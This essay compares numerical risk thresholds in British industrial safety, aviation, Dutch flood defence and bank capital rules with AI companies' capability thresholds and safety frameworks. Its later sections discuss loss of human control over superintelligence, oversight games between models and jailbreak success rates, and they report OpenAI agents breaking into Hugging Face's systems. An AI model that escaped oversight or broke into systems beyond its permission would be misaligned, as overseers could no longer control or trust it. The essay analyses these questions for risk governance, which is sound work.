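In practice, the upper limits seldom determine what an operator must do. About 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work in 1999–2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The duty to reduce risk further matters more. It requires an operator to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for major chemical sites, valued preventing one death at £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested multiplier on the benefit of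 up to 10 for the worst risks. At that value, a measure that prevents 0.01 expected deaths a year for 20 years is worth £330,000, but an operator close to the limit might have to spend £3.3 million on it.

The multiplier has no clear basis in law. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute (Nail 2025, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*). In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. It also appointed a panel to clarify how the industry should apply the three regions, without changing the framework.

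The government objected mainly to a regulatory target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The target is roughly the dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk of fatal cancer, assuming that one sievert carries a 5 per cent risk and smaller doses carry proportionally less. The government accepts that assumption but thinks regulators demand expensive improvements that bring no health benefit.

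The reform is behind schedule. Some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). The nuclear regulator expects to publish its revised assessment principles in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for*, 2026). In July 2026 the American regulator, the NRC, also proposed to keep its dose limits but weaken the duty to go below them, by removing the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026).

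### One in a billion flight hours

Regulators derived aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which applies to each failure that could destroy an aircraft, from accident records. At the time, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failures that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

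Regulators guessed that an aircraft has 100 ways its systems could fail catastrophically, and limited the probability of each to one in a billion per flight hour. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, the total risk would be ten times what regulators intended. Even with 100, a world fleet flying 60 million hours a year would have six of these accidents a year if every failure were at the limit. Most of these failures are much rarer than the limit allows, partly because regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The Federal Aviation Administration kept the one-in-a-billion limit when it revised the rule in 2024, and added requirements for faults that can stay hidden until a second failure occurs.

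A manufacturer can avoid the limit by rating a failure as less than catastrophic. Boeing did this with MCAS, a flight-control program on the 737 MAX, because it assumed pilots would correct an unwanted activation within seconds. The program relied on a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### How high to build a dyke

A flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands in 1953. The mathematician David van Dantzig then worked out how high the dykes should be, in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). In a simplified form of his method, raising a dyke by X metres costs k per metre, a flood causes damage V, and the yearly chance of a flood falls exponentially from its present value p₀ as the dyke rises. With an interest rate δ, the total cost of the dyke and all future floods is

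kX + V p₀ e^(−aX)/δ.

A larger a means that high water levels become rare more quickly. The total is lowest when another centimetre of dyke costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents. The yearly chance of a flood is then

p = kδ/(aV).

Suppose each extra metre of dyke height costs €100 million and makes floods ten times rarer (so a is 2.3), a flood would cost €20 billion, and the interest rate is 4 per cent. The best flood probability is then about 1 in 11,500 a year. If the present probability is 1 in 100 a year, the dyke has to be 2.06 metres higher to reach it.

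The required increase depends heavily on the tail of the distribution of water levels. If each extra metre of dyke actually makes floods only 3.2 times rarer, a dyke raised by 2.06 metres will let in a flood about once in 1,070 years, nearly eleven times as often as planned. Meeting the target would have required 3.5 metres. Engineers have to choose between these two increases by extrapolating from a record of high tides that is much shorter than 1,000 years.

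The Dutch government's advisers decided that dykes on the most populated part of the coast should withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reached each year. But a dyke can also fail at lower levels, for example when water seeps underneath it, so since 2017 the law has set standards for the chance of flooding itself. For most stretches of dyke, managers must start planning improvements when this chance reaches a level between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year. By 2050 nobody protected by the main dykes should have a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. The standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people or do great economic damage. Since 2024 the standards have been part of the Environment and Planning Act.

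### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk don't distinguish between a hundred separate deaths and one accident that kills a hundred people. To limit large accidents, regulators use an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's limit for a single industrial site is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more. HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable.

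One point doesn't determine a curve. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites drew a line through it with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales:

F = C/N, where C = 50/5,000 = 0.01.

This limit is a power law with α = 1, so it allows the same expected number of deaths a year from each tenfold range of death tolls. That number is C times the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3C, which is 0.023 deaths a year.

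The expected toll at a site on the line therefore depends on the maximum number of deaths assumed for a single accident. Adding up F for every N from 1 to the maximum gives 0.052 deaths a year if the maximum is 100, 0.075 if it is 1,000 and 0.144 if it is a million. HSE's guidance gives expected tolls of 75,000 for the upper boundary and 520 for the lower one, without units. These match deaths per million years, with a maximum of 1,000 deaths for the upper boundary and 100 for the lower. The guidance puts the lower boundary two orders of magnitude below the upper, but the expected toll falls by a factor of 144 because the assumed maximum is also lower.

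With a slope of −2, the line through HSE's point becomes F = 0.5/N².

| Deaths (N or more) | Highest yearly chance, slope −1 | Highest yearly chance, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

If the limit line has a slope of −2 and meets the British limit at 50 deaths, small accidents account for most of the expected deaths it allows. It allows 0.09 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people, but only 0.009 from those that kill between 100 and 1,000. The assumed maximum death toll therefore hardly affects the total. The Netherlands long used a slope of −2 for hazardous sites, with F = 0.001/N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. At 50 deaths, this is 500 times as strict as the British limit.

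If a site's true tail is fatter than the line, a regulator who checks only the published point, at 50 deaths, can miss that the site exceeds the limit at higher death tolls. For example, if a site's chance of killing 50 or more people is a tenth of the British limit but its α is 0.5, it reaches the limit at 5,000 deaths and exceeds it beyond that.

### Should large accidents count for more?

A slope of −2 implies that a death in a large accident matters more than a death in a small one. There are reasons to think so, since a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community, and the government may lose the public's trust. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that decisions about proportionate spending should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

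The argument against giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents is that a hundred people lose as much if they die separately as if they die together. A regulator that counts each death in a large accident as ten may spend money on preventing one such death that could have prevented nearly ten elsewhere. Paul Slovic and colleagues argued in 1984 that the number of deaths is also a poor guide to an accident's wider effects. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet it transformed the American nuclear industry. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE stopped recommending an explicit weight for large accidents and preferred to use the unweighted expected number of deaths.

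F–N lines can also lead to odd decisions, as Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997. Suppose the only possible accident at one site would kill 500 people and has a 1 in 40,000 chance of happening each year. The site fails the British line, which allows a chance of at most 1 in 50,000 for that many deaths. A second site, whose risk follows the line exactly up to 1,000 deaths, passes, even though it has six times the expected deaths (0.075 a year against 0.0125) and could have an accident twice as large.

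A company may be able to meet HSE's limit by dividing a site. The limit applies to everything one company controls in one location, so two companies that each own half of the same complex get two allowances. Even if no sites were divided, a country with 100 sites at the limit would have an accident with at least 50 deaths about once every 50 years.

Uncertainty is another argument for a steep line, even if no one values deaths differently. Estimates for the largest accidents are the least reliable because they extrapolate furthest from experience, so a regulator might reasonably want a larger gap between the estimate and the limit there. But it would be clearer to deal with that uncertainty directly, by deciding which estimate has to meet the limit.

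### Median, mean or percentile

Suppose an analyst describes her uncertainty about the yearly chance of an accident with a log-normal distribution whose median is 1 in 10 million and whose 95th percentile is 1 in 100,000. The limit is 1 in a million.

| Figure compared with the limit | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10 million | passes |
| Mean | about 1 in 200,000 | fails |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 100,000 | fails |

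The probability has a log-normal distribution, with a median of 1 in 10 million and a 95th percentile 100 times higher. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61, and the 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The logarithm of the probability therefore has a standard deviation σ of 4.61/1.645, or 2.8. The mean of a log-normal distribution is the median times e^(σ²/2), which here is 50 times the median, or 5 in a million. The highest 5 per cent of the possible values account for 88 per cent of that mean.

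The chance of an accident next year is the average over all the possible values, which is 5 in a million, even though there is a 79 per cent chance that the true value is below the limit. The median is a poor choice for a safety limit because the values above it could be a hundred times higher without changing it.

American nuclear regulators apply their safety goals to the mean of the risk distribution, which takes uncertainty into account only implicitly (NRC, 1999). In practice, NRC staff had not attached confidence levels to the goals. Two plants with the same mean therefore get the same result even if engineers understand one of them much better.

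Using a high percentile can be less cautious than using the mean. Suppose the analyst is even less certain and moves the 95th percentile up to 1 in 10,000, with the same median. The formula now gives a mean of about 7 in 10,000, but most of that comes from impossible probabilities greater than 1. Counting those as 1 lowers the mean to about 3 in 10,000, still three times the 95th percentile. A rule based on the 95th percentile would miss most of the risk here, because most of it comes from the top 5 per cent of the distribution.

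Using the mean gives operators a reason to do research, because ruling out the high values lowers the mean. It also gives them a reason to overstate their certainty. If the first analyst had put the 95th percentile at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the mean would have been about 1 in 4 million, and the activity would have passed easily. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. Experts' ranges are often too narrow even when the experts have nothing to gain, so the regulator needs someone independent to set or check the range.

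### Capital for banks and insurers

Financial regulators limit the chance that a firm's losses exceed its capital. Insurers in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A firm's value at risk at the 99.5 per cent level is the loss it has only a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding in a year. The EU revised its rules in 2025 but kept this standard. No insurer has 200 years of comparable data, so its value at risk at this level is always estimated with a model.

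Value at risk does not measure how large the losses beyond it could be. If a bank sells a contract with a 0.4 per cent chance of losing €10 billion, its value at risk at the 99.5 per cent level is zero, because the chance of loss is below 0.5 per cent. If it sells two such contracts that are independent, the chance of losing at least €10 billion rises to 0.8 per cent, and the value at risk rises to €10 billion. The bank could keep the reported figure at zero by putting the contracts in separate subsidiaries.

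Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 0.5 per cent. For a single contract it is €8 billion, because the bank loses €10 billion in four-fifths of those cases. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided that expected shortfall at the 97.5 per cent level should replace value at risk at the 99 per cent level for trading losses. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations respectively. Canada and Japan have adopted the change, while the EU and Britain have postponed it to 2027 or later.

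With a power-law tail, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times value at risk at the same level.

| Tail | Expected shortfall ÷ value at risk |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, worst 2.5 per cent | 1.2 |
| α = 3 | 1.5 |
| α = 1.5 | 3 |
| α = 1.1 | 11 |
| α of 1 or less | infinite |

When the tail exponent α is 1 or less, expected shortfall is infinite, so no amount of capital is enough. An estimate from a bank's own records would still be finite, but probably far too low. If losses have an upper limit, the true expected shortfall is finite but depends largely on that limit. When α is 0.5, for example, expected shortfall is √(vH), where v is value at risk and H is the largest possible loss. Raising H from 1,000v to 1,000,000v increases expected shortfall from about 32v to 1,000v, even though the bank's past losses would look much the same.

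Expected shortfall is also harder to check than value at risk. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed value at risk at the 99 per cent level about two or three times, and a supervisor can count them. To check expected shortfall, the supervisor has to estimate the average size of the worst losses from only a handful of them. The Basel rules still use value at risk for the routine comparison with actual results. A bank that wants a lower capital requirement can choose a model with a thinner tail, and years may pass before anyone can show that the choice was wrong.

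### When nobody can estimate the tail

A regulator could require the upper confidence limit on a risk to be below the threshold, so that the operator has to show that the data rule out any higher risk. This protects the public when samples are small, but it requires a huge amount of data for rare events. By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure is rarer than one in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one, or 50 years of flying by the whole world fleet. The method works best for parts that engineers can test cheaply. It fails if a company may keep trying. If a developer tests 20 versions of a product, each with a risk exactly at the threshold, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass at the 95 per cent level by luck.

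Engineers more often add a safety margin, building a structure to withstand more than the load they expect. How much this helps depends on the tail of the load distribution. Suppose the yearly peak load on a bridge follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10. A bridge that can bear 150 tonnes has a 1 in 3.5 million chance of overload each year, and strengthening it to 160 tonnes lowers the chance to one in a billion. If the tail were a power law with α = 2, the same extra strength would lower the chance by only 12 per cent. Margins add material and weight, and managers under pressure tend to treat an unused margin as spare capacity, as they did with the Space Shuttle's seals.

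British law requires employers to prove that they could not reasonably have done more. When a hazard is uncertain, HSE also assumes a credible bad scenario until someone shows otherwise. For instance, it may regulate a suspected carcinogen as if it does cause cancer. This puts the burden of proof on the people who know the technology best and profit from it, but they also write the risk analysis.

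In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document largely as paperwork. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) makes a similar complaint about nuclear safety cases. The taskforce wants operators to write them for their own use, not for the regulator's approval. The nuclear regulator has since published revised guidance intended to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

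Regulators can also cap the number of people exposed, which doesn't require estimating how likely an accident is. Britain does this for reactor sites. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) explains that developers must count the people living within 30 kilometres, giving more weight to those closer to the site. The weighted population must stay below the equivalent of 1,000 people per square kilometre all round the site, and 5,000 in any 30-degree slice. The nuclear industry dislikes this pass-or-fail test because it can exclude a site even when the planned reactor is much safer than older ones.

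A population cap also weakens if a town grows after the plant opens. Near chemical sites, HSE advises councils against most new housing where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million. It tolerates ten times that risk for people who already live beside such a site, because altering an existing plant costs much more than refusing permission for new houses.

A cap on the size of the loss itself is most valuable when the tail is fat. Suppose a company reduces its largest possible accident from 1,000 times some cut-off to 100 times, for example by storing less of a toxic chemical. The average size of accidents above the cut-off falls by only about 1 per cent if α is 2, but by 68 per cent if α is 0.5. Storing less means more frequent deliveries, which can cause accidents of their own. The company could also evade the cap by moving the chemical to a neighbouring site within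 reach of the same fire.

A liability cap differs from a safety limit because it restricts what a company has to pay without reducing the harm. American law limits the nuclear industry's liability for a single accident to about $16 billion. If the damage were greater, victims would have to bear the rest unless Congress voted to compensate them.

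## Thresholds for frontier AI

A nuclear regulator can compare a reactor's estimated frequency of core damage with a numerical target. AI companies mostly compare a model's test results with a written description of a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown security flaws without human help. If the model has that ability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. The descriptions don't include a probability of disaster, with or without the safeguards.

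### Compute, capability and risk

Some laws set thresholds by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law covers models above 10^26. These rules are easy to apply because a developer knows the number before training begins, but compute is a poor measure of danger. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take an eighth of that in three years, and a model trained then to have it will fall below California's threshold. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer testing.

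A model's capabilities are a better guide, though the same capability can carry very different risks. Suppose that 1,000 criminals a year try to use a model for a severe cyber attack, and that anyone who gets past its safeguards has a 1 per cent chance of success. If the safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, the yearly chance of at least one severe attack is about 10 per cent. If the safeguards stop 99.99 per cent, it is about 0.1 per cent. A test of the model's capabilities would give the same result in both cases.

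A risk threshold would distinguish the two cases, but a company can't apply one without estimating how many attackers there are and how often they succeed. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

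Suppose a company will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that somebody uses its model to start a deadly epidemic. It estimates that 50 people a year will seriously try, and that each would have a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The limit allows the model to add two in a million to each person's chance, so the capability threshold is a tripling of an attacker's chance of success. If there are really 500 such people, the threshold should be an increase of only 20 per cent. The company can look for an increase by giving volunteers laboratory tasks with and without the model, but it can't find out how many attackers there are by testing the model.

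Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit harm itself, whereas capability thresholds limit capabilities that may turn out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also put different dangers on one scale. Without that scale, a company might spend heavily to prevent a biological attack with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of happening and overlook an equally deadly cyber attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an inconvenient estimate. Because the threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it can stay the same as safety techniques improve.

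Their main argument against is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. A company that has to meet a number also has a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy they suggest is to ask separate assessors how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack, so that no single person controls the result. (Each assessor would have to assume that the earlier stages had succeeded, or multiplying the answers would repeat the mistake with the backup generators.)

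Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which means putting a value on lives and on future generations. Companies already make this decision whenever they release a model, and not stating a number only hides the decision. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set the number. Until risk estimates improve, they would not let a risk threshold settle a decision by itself. Crossing it could instead require a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run more tests.

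### What laws and company policies say in late 2026

The Seoul commitments let each company define its thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in some other way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues count twelve companies that have since published a framework and six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that promised one but have not (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025, revised in 2026).

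The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Companies that follow the code must set criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). The margin has to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that fail. A company may express its risk estimate as a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or just call the risk "moderate". The code doesn't fix an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand and both comply.

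California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments have since brought it close to California's wording, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws define how severe a catastrophe must be but set no limit on its probability. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less in its framework.

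Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap. The new version drops the company's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards are inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which other companies had not done when they weakened their frameworks.

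OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. This matters because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. The framework requires OpenAI to consider how likely severe harm is, but doesn't specify how low that likelihood must be.

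GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with significantly stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company kept its most powerful cyber tools for a limited group.

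Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work. ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action, and in software that calls the model directly, the task ends. Reaching the highest threshold therefore changed how OpenAI released Astra but didn't prevent the release.

| Rule | Harm it defines | Limit on the probability |
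|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "severe risks", which each company defines | none |
| EU code of practice | systemic risk, with criteria each company sets | none, though companies may choose one |
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | none |
| New York's RAISE Act | close to California's, after amendment | none |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | catastrophic harm | none |
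| OpenAI's framework | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | none |

In August, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI promised stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

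### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion and weighted the criteria by importance. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so many of the gaps are ones that at least one company has begun to fill.

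Meta scored 22 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and the other nine did worse. Meta describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from AI-assisted fraud. xAI gives numbers for misuse of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company says what probability of such an outcome it would accept. Without a probability, a limit like xAI's can't be applied literally, because every capable model has some chance of contributing to a hundred deaths.

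These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one could score well by making promises it doesn't keep. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had helped write one of the frameworks, and their criteria come from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the assessment. Scores for criteria such as "risk culture" therefore depend a good deal on the researchers' judgement, but anyone can verify the finding about probability by checking whether the documents state one. The researchers scored the version of Anthropic's policy in force before February 2026.

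### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

A developer can test a model's abilities before releasing it, but the risk also depends on attackers and defenders whom the developer doesn't control. Setting a threshold in advance gives the developer time to prepare. OpenAI cites June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and it responded with more testing, outside experts and extra security. It also wants models like Astra to help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. A fair estimate of such a model's risk would have to subtract the attacks that defenders prevent, which may be even harder to estimate than the attacks that succeed.

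Some companies say that the science isn't ready. Cohere leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers studies of their likelihood immature. Google DeepMind declines to say what risk it would accept from a model with goals of its own, because it regards its thresholds for that danger as exploratory.

Ziosi and colleagues reply that crossing a capability threshold shows mainly that harm is possible. Such thresholds often leave out the number of attackers and the state of society's defences, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards they trigger are strong enough. Stelling and colleagues add that if a company never states how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders can't see when it starts to tolerate more.

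Companies can loosen capability thresholds too. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is for AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, but the later version has only the word "substantially". xAI published specific thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version. Its model Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeds the draft's threshold for cyber ability.

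Every capability threshold implies some accepted risk, as the critics say, but the developers are right that a numerical estimate would often be too uncertain to show whether the risk exceeds a limit. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic started with AI's help runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so a limit of 1 per cent would be well within the range. This favours Koessler and colleagues' compromise, provided that companies publish the numbers they use to set their capability thresholds. Outsiders could then dispute the number of attackers a company had assumed, for instance, instead of having to guess it.

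### How small additions become a large total

Many companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, since a developer isn't responsible for every cyber attack in the world. Koessler and colleagues argue that the limit should be on the absolute increase, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

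The choice of baseline matters even more. Some companies compare a new model with what people can do unaided, others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If the baseline includes every model already on the market, it rises with each release.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack starts at 0.1 per cent, and five developers each release four models a year. One rule lets each release raise the current chance by at most 0.01 percentage points, and another lets each release raise it by at most a tenth of its current value.

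| Time | Releases so far | Chance if each adds 0.01 points | Chance if each adds a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 20 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 years | 40 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 years | 60 | 0.7% | 30% |

Every release complies with the rule, but after three years the chance is seven times its original level under the first rule and 300 times under the second. Ziosi and colleagues call this danger a "boiling frog" dynamic.

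European transport regulators also require new systems to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This rule works better for trains than for AI models, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model is added to those people can already use.

If each company measures the risk its model adds while competitors' models remain available, every company's measured contribution can be zero. Suppose that either of two companies' models would raise the chance of an attack from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and that having both would raise it no further. Withdrawing one model would change nothing while the other remained available, although the companies are together responsible for an increase of 0.9 percentage points. Neither model would count as a cause under a legal test of whether the harm would have happened without it.

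Several frameworks allow this kind of reasoning. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

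As the developers argue, a company that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone much safer. That is a reason for a regulator to limit the total risk from all companies. Someone would then have to divide the allowed risk among the companies, as aviation regulators divided theirs among 100 kinds of failure.

The same problem arises within a single model if a company sets a separate limit for each danger. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. Most AI frameworks have no combined limit, so a model could meet the separate limits for cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control even if nobody would accept the total risk.

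### Proposed numerical limits

Some numerical limits would be easy to check. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) should succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. By the 3/n rule, 300 failed attempts in a row would show this, if the attempts resembled those of real attackers. But a limit loose enough to verify with 300 attempts is too loose to stop a persistent attacker, who at a success rate of 1 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 300 tries.

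Regulators could also borrow a limit from other industries, where many regulators cap an individual's yearly risk of death at one in a million. Applied to AI and everyone on Earth, this limit would allow about 8,000 expected deaths a year. If the only danger were extinction, it would allow a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38 per cent, which no test or historical record could verify. It works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 50 times the limit.

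Limits on large accidents offer even less guidance, because an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any threshold within a very wide range. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous goods, and at 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

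The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. The AI experts' median forecast for 2100, at 3 per cent, is above that level, while the superforecasters' is below it.

Max Tegmark and his co-authors propose a quantity to estimate rather than a limit. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) they define the Compton constant as the probability that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, escapes human control. They named it after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to a story that they call apocryphal, he supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000. (A 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, the usual source of the story, gives about three in a million.)

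The constant applies to one attempt at control, in which weaker AI systems oversee a stronger one. If an attempt of this kind takes place once every τ years, and each has an independent chance p of failing, the probability of still being in control after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/τ).

If p is 3 in 100,000, the chance of losing control within ten years is 0.03 per cent with one attempt a year and about 10 per cent with one attempt a day. A limit on p therefore does little to limit the total risk without a limit on how often people make attempts.

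Tegmark and his co-authors measured oversight in four simple games between language models, such as a debate and a search for malicious code. They used the results to calculate how well a chain of overseers would do against a much stronger opponent, one that would outscore them about ten to one if the game were chess. They calculated that the overseers would win between 9 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the game. These figures are not estimates of the Compton constant, because losing a game isn't the same as losing control of a superintelligence. The researchers call for more realistic tests.

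Even realistic tests could hardly verify a limit of 3 in 100,000, because by the 3/n rule they would need 100,000 independent trials without a failure. A trial with a real superintelligence would also carry the risk that the limit is meant to control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists measuring the reliability of such oversight among the research still to be done. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak support for most of the steps that would lead to a loss of control, and describes the probability of such a loss as indeterminate.

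### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model wouldn't attempt it. Once a model reaches a level like Critical, the developer can no longer argue that it is incapable and has to rely on the safeguards or the model's behaviour.

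Those arguments are much less developed. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers have sketched how a developer might justify deploying a powerful model that could be working against it, but no one has yet demonstrated such a safety case.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits AI at all, because engineers developed it for mature systems whose dangers they largely understood. A safety case can't rule out dangers that its writers haven't thought of. As with the reports on particle colliders, the chance of an unnoticed flaw in it may also matter more than the risk it states. Still, outsiders can challenge specific claims in a written argument, which they can't do with a test score.

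When the evidence is this thin, the result often depends on who has to prove what. A regulator that must show a model is likely to escape control will fail, and the company may go ahead. But if the company must show that the model will almost certainly stay under control, it will also fail and have to stop. In October 2025 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that Tegmark leads, took the second approach, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

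Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense when the possible harm is irreversible and they have the relevant information. But it also delays any benefits, including medical ones, until they provide the proof. A regulator would still have to decide how much proof is enough, and "broad scientific agreement" is no easier to measure than a probability, although people could vote on it.

### Liability and insurance

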